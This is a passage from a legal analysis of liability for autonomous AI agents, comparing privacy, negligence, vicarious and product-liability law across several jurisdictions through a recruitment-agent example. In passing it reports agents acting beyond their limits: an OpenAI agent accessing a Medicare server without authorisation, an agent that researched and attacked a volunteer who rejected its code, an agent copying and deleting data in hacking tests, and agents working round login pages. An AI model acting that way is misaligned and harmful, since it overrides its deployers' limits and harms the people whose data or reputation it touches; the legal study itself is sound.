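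Even where the information is private enough, she must prove intent. In *O'Donnell v. United States* (1989), a federal appeals court held that an intrusion is intentional only if the defendant believed, or was substantially certain, that it had no permission. The recruitment firm knew that its agent had no permission to enter the members-only pages, but it didn't want the agent to enter them, and its ban is evidence of that. The law doesn't recognise beliefs or intentions in the software itself.

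California bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but the candidate must still prove intent as part of her claim.

### Misuse of private information in England

English law has no general tort of intrusion. Its nearest equivalent is misuse of private information. This tort developed from breach of confidence after the House of Lords ruled in 2004 that a newspaper had wrongly published details of the model Naomi Campbell's treatment for drug addiction. The claimant must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. If so, the court weighs the claimant's privacy against the defendant's rights, usually freedom of expression.

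People can normally expect privacy in information about their health. Posting about her illness counts against the candidate, though less so if only her friends could see the post. The firm would have little to weigh against her privacy, because it had no use for the information.

The tort has a weaker intent requirement than its American counterpart. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court said it involves strict liability for deliberate acts, rather than liability for lack of care. The defendant must have deliberately done something with the information, but doesn't have to have known that this was wrongful. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court therefore threw out a claim against a retailer whose customers' data hackers had taken, because the retailer had failed to stop the hackers but had not used the data itself.

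The recruitment firm is in a weaker position than that retailer because its own system wrote the note. The candidate could argue that the firm deliberately ran software to record findings about her, and that this is enough even though nobody chose this particular finding. The argument is good but untested. If a consultant later reads the note and takes it into account, a human has deliberately used the information, so the claim doesn't depend on what the agent intended. The Court of Appeal held in *Gulati v MGN* (2015), a phone-hacking case, that claimants can recover damages for losing control of private information without proving distress.

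The older claim of breach of confidence may work better for the members-only pages. Under *Tchenguiz v Imerman* (2010), it covers copying a document that the defendant realised, or ought to have realised, was confidential to the claimant. "Ought to have realised" is an objective test, so the fact that software did the copying helps a defendant less. The candidate would still have to show that a list of her past jobs was confidential.

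### Australia's statutory tort

Australia's tort of serious invasion of privacy came into force on 10 June 2025, in Schedule 2 to the Privacy Act 1988. QLS Proctor's *A new cause of action for serious invasions of privacy* (2025) sets out what a claimant must show:

- The defendant intruded on the claimant's seclusion, misused information relating to the claimant, or did both.
- A person in the claimant's position would have had a reasonable expectation of privacy.
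- The invasion was intentional or reckless.
- The invasion was serious.
- The public interest in the claimant's privacy outweighed any competing public interest.

Under the Act, misusing information includes collecting it, so the candidate could sue over the note even if the firm never used it. She wouldn't have to prove damage either, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. But she would have to sue within one year of learning about the invasion of privacy or three years of its happening, whichever comes first. If the note stayed unread in an agent's log for three years, her claim would expire before she knew about it.

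The fault requirement is the main obstacle, and the legislators chose it deliberately. *Serious Invasions of Privacy in the Digital Era*, the Australian Law Reform Commission's 2014 report, had recommended that the tort cover intentional and reckless invasions but not negligent ones. The Act uses the federal Criminal Code's definition of recklessness. A person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and take it anyway, without justification in the circumstances they know about. A firm that never thought about what its agent might record would therefore be careless rather than reckless.

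The law firm Sparke Helmore, writing after the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, doubts that an individual could get evidence of what an AI company did to cause an invasion of privacy, let alone evidence of recklessness. It suggests seeking evidence from documents disclosed under court orders and from the information that organisations must give about data breaches. Both depend on the claimant knowing that something happened.

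Private individuals and many small businesses can generally be sued under the tort, even though the rest of the Privacy Act largely exempts them, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Is your business at risk* explains. If a home user in Melbourne discovers that an agent has built a file on a neighbour and lets it continue, the neighbour may have a claim.

Stuart's *Statutory tort of serious invasion of privacy applied for the first time* reports that an Australian court first granted relief under the tort in *Kurraba Group v Williams* (2025). The defendant was a person sued over his own conduct, so the case doesn't settle how the fault requirement applies to software.

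### Can a claimant prove intent some other way?

American law sometimes treats people as intending a result they didn't want, if they knew it was certain, or substantially certain, to follow from what they did. A candidate could argue that anyone who lets an agent search social media knows it will record somebody's illness.

Suppose the agent writes an unnecessary health note in one of every 200 checks. Over 2,000 candidates, the firm should expect ten such notes, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%, but the chance for any particular candidate is 0.5%. The newer *Restatement (Third)* limits the rule that treats knowledge of harm as intent. It applies only when the defendant knows the harm will befall a particular victim, or someone in a small group in one area. Without that limit, a carmaker would "intend" every accident it could predict from statistics. The argument that the firm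 intends the harm because it is almost certain to happen to somebody therefore probably fails.

Recklessness fits the facts better than intent, because awareness of a substantial risk is enough. Useful evidence would include earlier notes in the firm's logs, a warning from the supplier, or a decision to switch off a filter because it slowed the agent down. The "fair game" line in MJ Rathbun's configuration file would help a claimant prove recklessness only if the operator had read it and realised what the agent might do with it. A claimant can rely on recklessness under the Australian Act, which mentions it, but American courts are less certain to accept it, because the usual definition of intrusion mentions only intention.

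In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose rules for AI that don't require proof of a guilty mind. They observe that the law already has two ways to avoid requiring that proof. It can ascribe an intention, as when it presumes that people intended the consequences of their acts, or it can compare the defendant's conduct with a reasonable person's, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. They would use both for AI. The law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a claim against a human would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead have to act reasonably.

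Ayres and Balkin justify their position by arguing that intent requirements exist mainly to protect human freedom. American law lets public figures sue for defamation only if the speaker knew that a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was, because people afraid of being sued would say too little. Software has no freedom to protect and no fear of lawsuits, so they see no reason to let its users benefit from the rule. They add that people shouldn't be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

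Under that approach, the candidate wouldn't have to prove that the firm meant to record her illness. She could point out that the firm put no limit on what its agent saved, even though a reasonable firm would have expected health information to turn up on social media.

Ayres and Balkin discuss defamation and copyright, and their reasoning doesn't transfer perfectly to privacy. An intent requirement in a privacy tort protects the freedom to look things up, and a deployer, whether a person or a company run by people, still has that freedom when it searches through software. If every unreasonable search by an agent were an intrusion, people might avoid using agents for legitimate research. This objection is stronger for a journalist or a private user than for a firm that could have added a filter.

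Judges' power to adopt the proposal also varies by jurisdiction. American state courts developed the intrusion tort and could adapt it, but Australian judges must apply the Act's words "intentional or reckless". Replacing those words with a reasonableness test would cover negligent invasions, which the Act leaves out.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. It relies on experiments in which agents persisted with a goal and formed their own strategies. Gervais and Nay don't want AI systems to become legal persons. The law firm Jones Walker explains that their scheme lets a court attribute intent to an identifiable developer, deployer or user without giving the system any legal status.

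This would help most with prohibited collection. An agent that meets a login page, tries several ways round it and then copies what it finds looks more purposeful than one that writes a single stray note. But even if the court inferred intent from that behaviour, it would still need a reason to attribute the intent to a firm that had expressly forbidden the collection.

### Negligence

Negligence doesn't require intent, so an agent's lack of a mind doesn't prevent a claim. The candidate would have to prove that the firm owed them a duty of care and was careless, that the harm was foreseeable, and that it is a kind of harm the law compensates.

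Foreseeability is easier to establish than it sounds, because a defendant has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. A firm that could expect some health notes therefore can't defend itself by saying it didn't expect a particular one.

A duty of care is harder to establish, at least in England. In *Warren v DSG Retail*, the High Court also rejected a claim in negligence, reasoning that a separate duty of care was unnecessary where data protection legislation already imposed duties. That decision is little help to a claimant who turns to negligence because her data protection claim is weak. It is less clear what a court would do if the legislation didn't apply at all, as with an exempt private user. American courts disagree about duties to protect data. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) that an employer had to take reasonable care of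 employee data it collected and stored on computers connected to the internet.

A negligence claim often fails because of the type of harm. English negligence law doesn't compensate distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. If the candidate lost a job because of the note, her loss would be purely financial, and courts compensate that only in limited situations. Her case resembles one of them, *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), in which the House of Lords held that an employer owed a former employee a duty to take care over a reference. A recruitment firm that carelessly passed on an agent's false statement about a candidate could face a similar claim, although it never employed her.

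In American federal courts, a claimant must also have suffered a concrete injury before the court can hear the case. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them couldn't sue over the false alerts, because the agency hadn't sent their files to anyone during the period in question. A note that stays in the recruitment firm's files looks similar, but a person who proves an intrusion has an injury that courts have long recognised.

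The people who built the agent may be partly responsible. Ayres and Balkin argue that designers should take reasonable care in training, filtering and testing, and keep updating their systems as new problems appear. They developed these duties for models that generate defamatory text, but a filter that stops an agent from saving health information would be an obvious equivalent for data gathering.

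Reasonable care also can't prevent every harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if careful use of agents can't eliminate the risk to other people. If the firm took every sensible precaution and the agent still recorded the illness, the candidate would lose a negligence claim, however serious her injury.

### How each claim fares in the recruitment example

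The table assumes that a court would attribute the agent's acts to the firm, so that only the other elements are in doubt.

| Claim | Version one: public profile | Version two: note about the illness | Version three: members-only pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion upon seclusion (US) | Fails, because the profile is public | Fails if the posts were public; otherwise she must still prove intent | Weak on both intent and offensiveness |
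| Misuse of private information (England) | Fails | Possible if she restricted the posts, and stronger once staff use the note | Weak for job history; breach of confidence may be better |
| Serious invasion of privacy (Australia) | Fails | Possible if she restricted the posts and the firm knowingly took the risk | Needs recklessness, and may not be serious enough |
| Negligence | Fails, because there is no harm | Only with a recognised kind of harm | Only with a recognised kind of harm |

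These torts protect private matters, so the sensitivity of the data often counts for more than how far the agent strayed from its instructions. An agent that records someone's illness without breaking any rule is more likely to create a privacy claim than one that copies employment dates despite an explicit ban.

### California: businesses, service providers and wiretaps

Privacy statutes outside Europe mostly avoid the problem of intent by placing duties on organisations. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines a "business" as a for-profit company that, alone or with others, determines the purposes and means of processing consumers' personal information. This is close to the GDPR's definition of a controller, and it is similarly unclear whether a company "determines" a purpose that nobody chose.

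The Act also requires a company to have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, or to buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or to earn at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small recruitment firm would fall outside the Act. A "service provider", much like a processor, handles information for a business under a written contract that restricts what the provider may do with it.

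Under the CCPA, collecting information includes accessing it by any means, so an agent can collect data by opening a page. The business must keep its collection reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purposes. The note about the illness could violate that requirement, unless the Act's exclusion for public information covers the post. A violation doesn't have to be intentional, though the maximum penalty is about three times as high if it is. The candidate couldn't enforce this rule herself, because the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

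Individuals can sue under California's wiretap law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which forbids listening in on certain communications without everyone's consent and allows $5,000 in damages for each violation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies' customer service lines sued Google because its AI software had listened to and transcribed their calls. In February 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss the case. At that stage, the plaintiffs only had to allege that Google could use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did. Other judges have required that the software supplier actually use the data for its own purposes.

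The software in *Ambriz* did what Google had built it to do, so the case doesn't show that a supplier is liable when an agent decides on its own to record someone. Wiretap law covers communications while they are taking place or in transit. It could apply if the recruitment agent interviewed the candidate by telephone, but it is unlikely to apply if the agent read an old post.

### Australia's Privacy Principles

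The thirteen Australian Privacy Principles in Australia's Privacy Act bind federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million and some smaller ones. The Act doesn't distinguish controllers from processors, so each organisation is responsible for the information it collects or holds. An organisation may collect only the personal information it reasonably needs for its functions or activities, must use lawful and fair means, and generally needs consent to collect sensitive information such as health data.

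Under the Act, an organisation "collects" information only if it gathers it for inclusion in a record or a generally available publication. An agent that reads a post without keeping it may therefore not have collected anything, although its logs often retain the text. The note about the candidate's illness is a record. The firm didn't need the information and had no consent to collect it, and the principle on collection has no general exception for facts that people have made public. In 2021 the Australian regulator found that Clearview AI had broken these rules by scraping photographs of faces without consent and by unfair means.

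None of this depends on intent. For the most serious breaches, companies face maximum penalties of A$50 million, three times the benefit they obtained or 30% of turnover during the breach, according to Wotton Kearney's *Cyber Reporting Obligations Guide* (2025).

### If the Medicare files had contained personal information

Nobody has shown that the OpenAI agent took personal information from the Medicare statistics service. If it had, Australian law would have placed different duties on the agency that held the information and the company whose agent took it.

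Because Services Australia held the information, it had to take reasonable steps to protect it from unauthorised access. After learning of a suspected breach, it would have had 30 days to assess it. If serious harm to anyone was likely, it would have had to notify both the regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), and the people affected as soon as practicable.

The Australian Privacy Principles would have bound OpenAI if it had an "Australian link", which a foreign company has if it carries on business in Australia. Its agent's transcripts would probably count as records, so OpenAI would have collected health information without consent and by means that were hardly lawful. It would have had to take reasonable steps to tell the people concerned and to destroy information it didn't need. Showing that no employee had wanted the data would not have been a defence.

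It is harder to apply the existing rules to OpenAI's delay in reporting the incident. Sparke Helmore expects that an AI provider will generally have to supply details of an eligible data breach. But the notification scheme applies to the organisation that holds the information when someone accesses it without authorisation, and in June that was Services Australia. In September 2026 the Attorney-General proposed replacing "as soon as practicable" with a 72-hour deadline, according to Cyber Daily's *Australian organisations may soon face a 72-hour data breach reporting deadline* (2026). The 72 hours would start when an organisation became aware of an eligible breach, so the deadline would not have shortened the 83 days before OpenAI told Services Australia.

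A patient suing OpenAI under the privacy tort would have had to prove recklessness. The patient could have pointed to OpenAI's decision to run the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, but would also have needed evidence that someone at OpenAI knew of a substantial risk that the agent would break into systems holding private information.

The same problem arises in criminal law. OpenAI said in an email quoted by Information Age that the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back. Unauthorised modification of data is an offence under the Criminal Code, but Sparke Helmore notes that prosecutors must prove a person intended it, which could be difficult when an AI model acts on its own.

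The announcements in the *Media centre* of the Australian regulator, the OAIC, from 29 July to 4 November 2026 include no finding on the incident and no mention of an investigation of OpenAI, though the regulator may have an inquiry it hasn't announced. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, has said AI companies calling for more regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already".

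## Does tort law treat the agent as a tool, an employee or a product?

A candidate who sues a recruitment firm in tort because its AI agent made a note about her illness has to show that the firm is responsible for something none of its staff did. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the note counts as the firm's own act. If it treats the agent like an employee, the firm is liable for what the agent does in the course of its task, even if the firm took every care. If it treats the agent as a product, the company that made the agent is liable for harm caused by its defects. Product liability is a claim in its own right, but under the other two theories the candidate also needs a tort that covers what happened to her, such as misuse of private information or negligence.

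### The agent as a tool

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law on acting for others, supports the tool theory. According to its commentary, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program's malfunction therefore has the same legal consequences for its user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated it.

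This doesn't make users liable for all the harm an agent causes. Suppose a robot lawnmower crosses its boundary and ruins a neighbour's flower bed. Its owner can't blame the mower, but the neighbour would usually have to show that the owner set the boundary carelessly or ignored earlier failures. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for a machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the responsible person took.

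In version one of the recruitment example, where the agent reads a public profile to check employment dates, nobody has committed a tort. In version two, under the tool theory, the firm itself recorded the candidate's illness, using software. This theory helps the candidate most if she sues for misuse of private information, which requires a deliberate act but not knowledge that the act was wrongful. It helps her least with the American tort of intrusion, because the firm didn't intend to intrude and a tool can't intend anything.

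In version three, the firm had told the agent to stay out of an association's members-only pages. If the agent is treated as a tool, that ban works like the mower's boundary. The copying is still the firm's act, but the ban is evidence about how careful the firm was.

Treating the agent as a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the American appeals court decided that Perplexity's shopping assistant was its user's tool, partly because the browser ran on the user's machine. When a recruitment firm rents an agent that runs on the supplier's servers, both companies are using it in some sense. German courts have begun to decide whose tool an agent is by asking who controls the software.

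### Google's AI summaries

In January 2026, a Google search for a German publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the summary Google places with its search results. The answer was yes, the publisher was known for dubious practices, and the summary linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with. The publisher complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later produced a similar summary.

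On 28 May, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law allows an injunction against anyone who causes or contributes to an interference with another person's rights. Courts had treated search engines as indirect contributors, which have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious infringement. The Munich court instead held Google directly responsible because it considered the summaries Google's own statements.

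According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries had their own wording and structure instead of listing results. They also contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and the first source cited didn't mention the publisher. The owners of the linked websites had never made those claims, so the publisher would have had nobody to sue over them if Google weren't responsible. The court attributed the results to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

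Google argued that readers know not to trust AI blindly and could check the links. The court replied that the possibility of checking a statement doesn't release whoever made it from liability.

Part of this reasoning applies to collecting data. The court attributed the claims to Google, which ran the system, even though nobody there wrote or wanted them. A German court could likewise attribute a note made by a firm's agent to the firm. The argument about leaving no gap also applies, since the candidate can't sue a social network for a note the network never wrote.

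But the judgment concerned statements to the public. The court asked how a reasonable reader would understand the summary, and a private note in an agent's memory has no outside reader. The publisher wanted an injunction, which doesn't require fault under German law, whereas damages under the main German tort provision require intent or negligence. Google both built the system and offered it to the public, so the court didn't have to choose between a supplier and a deployer.

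A judgment by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on 12 May is more useful on that last point. Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, had a chatbot on its website that told visitors its two managing directors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. They are doctors but not specialists. The company said the chatbot worked largely autonomously. According to HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court held that the chatbot's answers were the company's own conduct and that an AI isn't a "third party". The test was whether the company was responsible for the tool and had enough influence over it. The company met this test because it could give the chatbot instructions and filter its answers by keyword.

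A recruitment firm that writes its agent's standing instructions and chooses its sources has the same kind of influence. The Hamm test therefore suggests that the deployer is responsible even when another company built the software. However, the case was about misleading advertising, and an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice is open.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these rulings and earlier ones from Frankfurt and Hamburg as a convergence across different branches of German law, but the trend is less settled than that. On 1 June a Berlin court refused to attribute AI search summaries to the search engine's operator, reasoning that users understand the summaries as drawn from other websites and that the operator merely provides the technical framework (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The Berlin case concerned trademarks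 and unfair competition, so the two courts weren't applying the same law. Google also planned to appeal the Munich ruling (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

A deployer whose agent gathers data can rely less on the Berlin court's reasoning than a search engine can. A search engine can plausibly present itself as an intermediary between readers and other people's websites, but a recruitment firm that sends an agent to research a candidate isn't passing on information for anyone else.

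### The agent as an employee

The candidate would have an easier claim if the firm were liable as an employer, because she wouldn't have to prove that it had been careless. English courts ask whether the defendant employed the wrongdoer or had a relationship with them similar to employment. They then ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the wrongdoer was authorised to do that it can fairly count as part of the job.

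The leading English case on an employee who misused personal data is *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* ([2020] UKSC 12). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning. In November 2013 the supermarket chain told him to send payroll data to its outside auditors. He did so, but secretly kept a copy. Two months later he put the details of almost 100,000 employees on a file-sharing website, and in March 2014 he sent them to three newspapers. A criminal court sentenced him to eight years in prison, and more than 9,000 current and former employees sued Morrisons.

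The lower courts held Morrisons liable, reasoning that Skelton's leak followed from the task it had given him. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. Skelton's job was to send the data to the auditors, and the opportunity this gave him to leak them wasn't enough to make Morrisons liable. It mattered greatly whether he was acting on his employer's business or for purely personal reasons, and he was pursuing a vendetta. The Court also held that data protection legislation doesn't rule out vicarious liability, so an employer can be liable for this kind of wrong on different facts.

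An employee who breaks a rule is usually still acting within the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver did so and caused an accident. The company was liable because he had been trying to win passengers for it. A human consultant who entered the members-only pages to confirm a candidate's dates would be in much the same position. If the law treats the agent as an employee, the ban in version three gives the firm little protection.

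### What could count as an agent's departure from its task?

*Morrison* distinguished between acting on an employer's business and acting for personal reasons, which is hard to apply to an AI agent because it has no grudges or private life. If the test were applied literally, an agent would never count as acting for personal reasons, so its deployer would be liable for everything it did. That liability would be wider than an employer's liability for human staff.

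A court could look instead at how the collection related to the assigned work. In version two, the agent wrote the note during the check the consultant had asked for and saved it in the candidate's file. The note was useless, but an overzealous assistant might have written it too. If the agent had finished the check and then followed the candidate's posts for another six months, the connection to the assigned work would be much weaker.

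The closest parallel to Skelton is MJ Rathbun, the agent that researched and attacked the software volunteer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. A human assistant who did this would seem to be settling a personal score, and the assistant's employer would certainly cite *Morrison*. But unlike Skelton's victims, who could sue him personally, Shambaugh could sue only the agent's operator. If courts ever applied vicarious liability to software, this would be a reason to excuse operators less often than employers when an agent departs from its assigned task.

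Prompt injection is a better example of a real departure, because the agent then serves an attacker's purpose and there is a human wrongdoer to sue.

Treating the agent as an employee would also produce different results in different countries. In Germany, an employer can avoid tort liability for an employee's acts by proving that it selected and supervised the employee with proper care. A candidate there would benefit mainly because the burden of proof on that question would fall on the firm.

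### Does vicarious liability need a human wrongdoer?

The main objection to treating an agent as an employee comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which says software can't commit a wrong for which the firm would be liable, because software isn't a legal person. The UKJT took this position in its draft statement and kept it in the final version, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

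One reply is that the reasons for vicarious liability apply whether or not the worker is human. The firm benefits from the work, creates the risk and can insure against it. In *AI and Liability*, security expert Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable when its human writers make mistakes, and excusing it when software makes the same mistakes would reward it for replacing the writers. Air Canada sought a similar excuse in 2024, arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for the discount the chatbot had promised.

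Schneier makes a good case for holding deployers responsible, but courts can often do that by treating the agent as a tool rather than an employee. The Canadian tribunal, for instance, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The tool theory leaves a gap when a deployer has taken proper care, because an employer who had done the same would still be liable for a careless employee. English courts are unlikely to fill that gap on policy grounds alone, because in *BXB* (2023) the UK Supreme Court confined the policy reasons for vicarious liability to a final check in difficult cases.

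Another reply is that the law could attribute the worker's *acts* to the employer, rather than the worker's *liability*. The employer would then commit the tort itself, even if the worker couldn't. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a woman was injured through her husband's carelessness at the pub where they both worked. Spouses couldn't then sue each other, but their employer still had to pay. Lord Denning, one of the judges, reasoned that the employer's liability was its own. The House of Lords rejected that reasoning three years later, and the husband was in any case a person capable of carelessness. This reply therefore needs a change in English law.

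American courts have used the law of agency differently. Job applicants are suing Workday, which sells software for screening applications, over alleged discrimination. In 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers, who had delegated part of their hiring to it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the screening tool, rather than the company, as the agent. Treating the company as the agent avoids the objection that software is not a legal person. It also makes the supplier liable, but it depends on anti-discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, and privacy torts have no equivalent wording.

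### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's alternatives

Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs the UKJT, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Courts don't have to follow the final statement, but they are likely to take it seriously because they have decided very few cases about AI harm.

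Because an AI agent is not an employee, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) relies mostly on negligence to assign liability. It considers it "highly likely" that the developer or deployer of an AI system, or both, would be liable for harm the system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that much depends on the system's capabilities, its autonomy and how closely someone supervised it or should have done.

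The candidate seems likely to establish foreseeability. But English negligence law doesn't compensate ordinary distress, so she could satisfy the UKJT's test and still recover no damages for the note.

According to Whittaker, the UKJT expects the developer of a narrowly targeted application to be liable more readily than the developer of a general-purpose model, who usually can't foresee every use. The supplier of a specialised recruitment agent is therefore more likely to be liable than the company whose model it uses. However, the UKJT accepts that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger", which A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists among the conclusions that may surprise readers.

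The final statement also discusses *non-delegable duties*, which an organisation keeps even if it gives the work to someone else. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, though it could ask the developer to contribute. Mishcon de Reya notes that the organisation is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the use of AI.

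A non-delegable duty achieves much of what vicarious liability would, without requiring a human wrongdoer. But such duties are rare, and courts recognise them mainly where a vulnerable person is in an organisation's care, as in schools, hospitals and prisons. The leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a pupil who suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. A job candidate isn't in a recruitment firm's care, and the established duties protect people's physical safety rather than their privacy.

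The UKJT also considers cases in which several parties contribute to the same harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. A claimant may then have to show only that a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. The candidate probably wouldn't need this rule, because if the firm could have prevented the note by blocking social networks, and the supplier could have prevented it by filtering out health data, each failure caused the note in the ordinary sense.

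### The agent as a product

Product liability makes the manufacturer responsible. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An agent placed on the market earlier remains under a 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counts as a product. A later update that substantially changes the agent may bring it under the new rules.

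The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. The supplier of a recruitment agent would be its manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model could be liable as the manufacturer of a component. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control. Writing ordinary instructions for an agent probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the directive could leave out much of the software that private users run at home.

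A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how the product can be expected to behave if it learns or acquires new features after release. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This rules out autonomy as an excuse more clearly than anything in the GDPR.

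The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. She can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume the defect or the causal link once she has shown that it is likely. In version three, the supplier's logs might show that the agent ignored a setting that blocked the association's website, which would be good evidence of a defect. Version two is less clear, because the supplier could say that the agent's settings allowed it to save whatever seemed relevant.

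The candidate would nevertheless probably lose both claims, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data that aren't used for professional purposes

The recitals state that privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial loss "should not by themselves trigger liability" under the directive. They also distinguish the destruction of data from leaks and breaches of data protection rules, for which people can still claim compensation under the GDPR. Under the directive, the candidate could claim for a psychiatric illness she developed after learning about the note, but not for ordinary distress or a lost job.

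This produces an odd result when an agent both copies and deletes data, as Claude Opus 4.7 did during one of Anthropic's hacking tests. If a commercially available agent copied and deleted someone's family photographs, the directive would cover the deletion but not the copying, even if the owner had a backup and cared only about who had seen the photographs. A person who can restore lost data for free may also have no financial loss to claim.

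The UK hasn't adopted the new directive. Whittaker explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product, such as a robot, and that the Law Commission intends to review this. In the United States, claimants have begun to argue that AI systems are defectively designed or lack adequate warnings. Florida's attorney general has made such an argument against OpenAI, according to PYMNTS. Those claims have mainly concerned mental health and safety, and a private note about someone's illness would be a much less conventional basis for a product claim.

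### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has partly avoided choosing between these theories. Under AB 316, a state law in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that they may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to others).

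Suppose the candidate sues the recruitment firm for negligence in California. The firm can't avoid responsibility by saying that the agent recorded the candidate's illness on its own, but it can still argue that a reasonable firm wouldn't have expected the agent to do so. The difference may be slight in practice, because the same evidence will often support both arguments. Courts will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability is just the forbidden defence reworded.

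The statute removes an excuse without creating a claim, so the candidate must still prove every element of the tort she alleges, including the firm's carelessness if she sues for negligence or its intent if she sues for intrusion.

AB 316 also doesn't specify how the developer, the supplier and the firm divide the damages. In California injury cases, a careless defendant generally pays only its own share of damages for distress and other non-financial harm. Suppose a jury awarded the candidate $10,000 for distress and put 60% of the blame on the firm and 40% on the supplier. If that rule applied, the firm would owe $6,000 and the supplier $4,000. If the supplier were insolvent, the candidate would lose the $4,000. Under the GDPR, she could claim the full amount from either company that was responsible for the damage.

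### Who pays for each grade of collection

In the table, the firm rents the agent from a supplier. The employee column shows what would happen if courts extended vicarious liability to software, which English law doesn't currently allow.

| Grade | Tool | Employee | Product, under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified: the public profile | Nobody, because there is no tort | Nobody, because there is no tort | Nobody, because there is neither a defect nor covered damage |
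| Off-purpose: the note about the illness | The firm, if the candidate proves a tort, including any fault it requires | The firm, even if it took care, unless the agent had strayed too far from its task | The supplier, but only if the agent was defective and she suffered covered damage, such as a psychiatric illness |
| Prohibited: the members-only pages | The firm, if the candidate proves a tort; the ban may help show that it took care | Probably the firm, because a ban on a method rarely takes the act outside the job | The supplier, if the agent was defective; copying job history is unlikely to cause covered damage |

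The theories differ most when the firm has been careful. Suppose it blocked the agent's access to social networks and tested the agent, but a faulty update removed the block and the agent recorded the candidate's illness. If the law treated the agent as a tool, she would have no negligence claim, though she might still argue misuse of private information. Treating it as an employee would make the firm liable for conduct that would have been wrongful in a human consultant. The supplier is the obvious party to blame for the update, but it would not be liable under the EU directive unless her distress had become a psychiatric illness.

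A firm that has to pay the candidate will want the supplier to share the cost. In England, it can claim a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 only if the supplier is also liable to her for the same damage. If the supplier committed no tort against her, the firm has to rely on its contract with the supplier, which may limit how much it can recover.

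## Where do current laws leave no one who can be held responsible, and what would change that?

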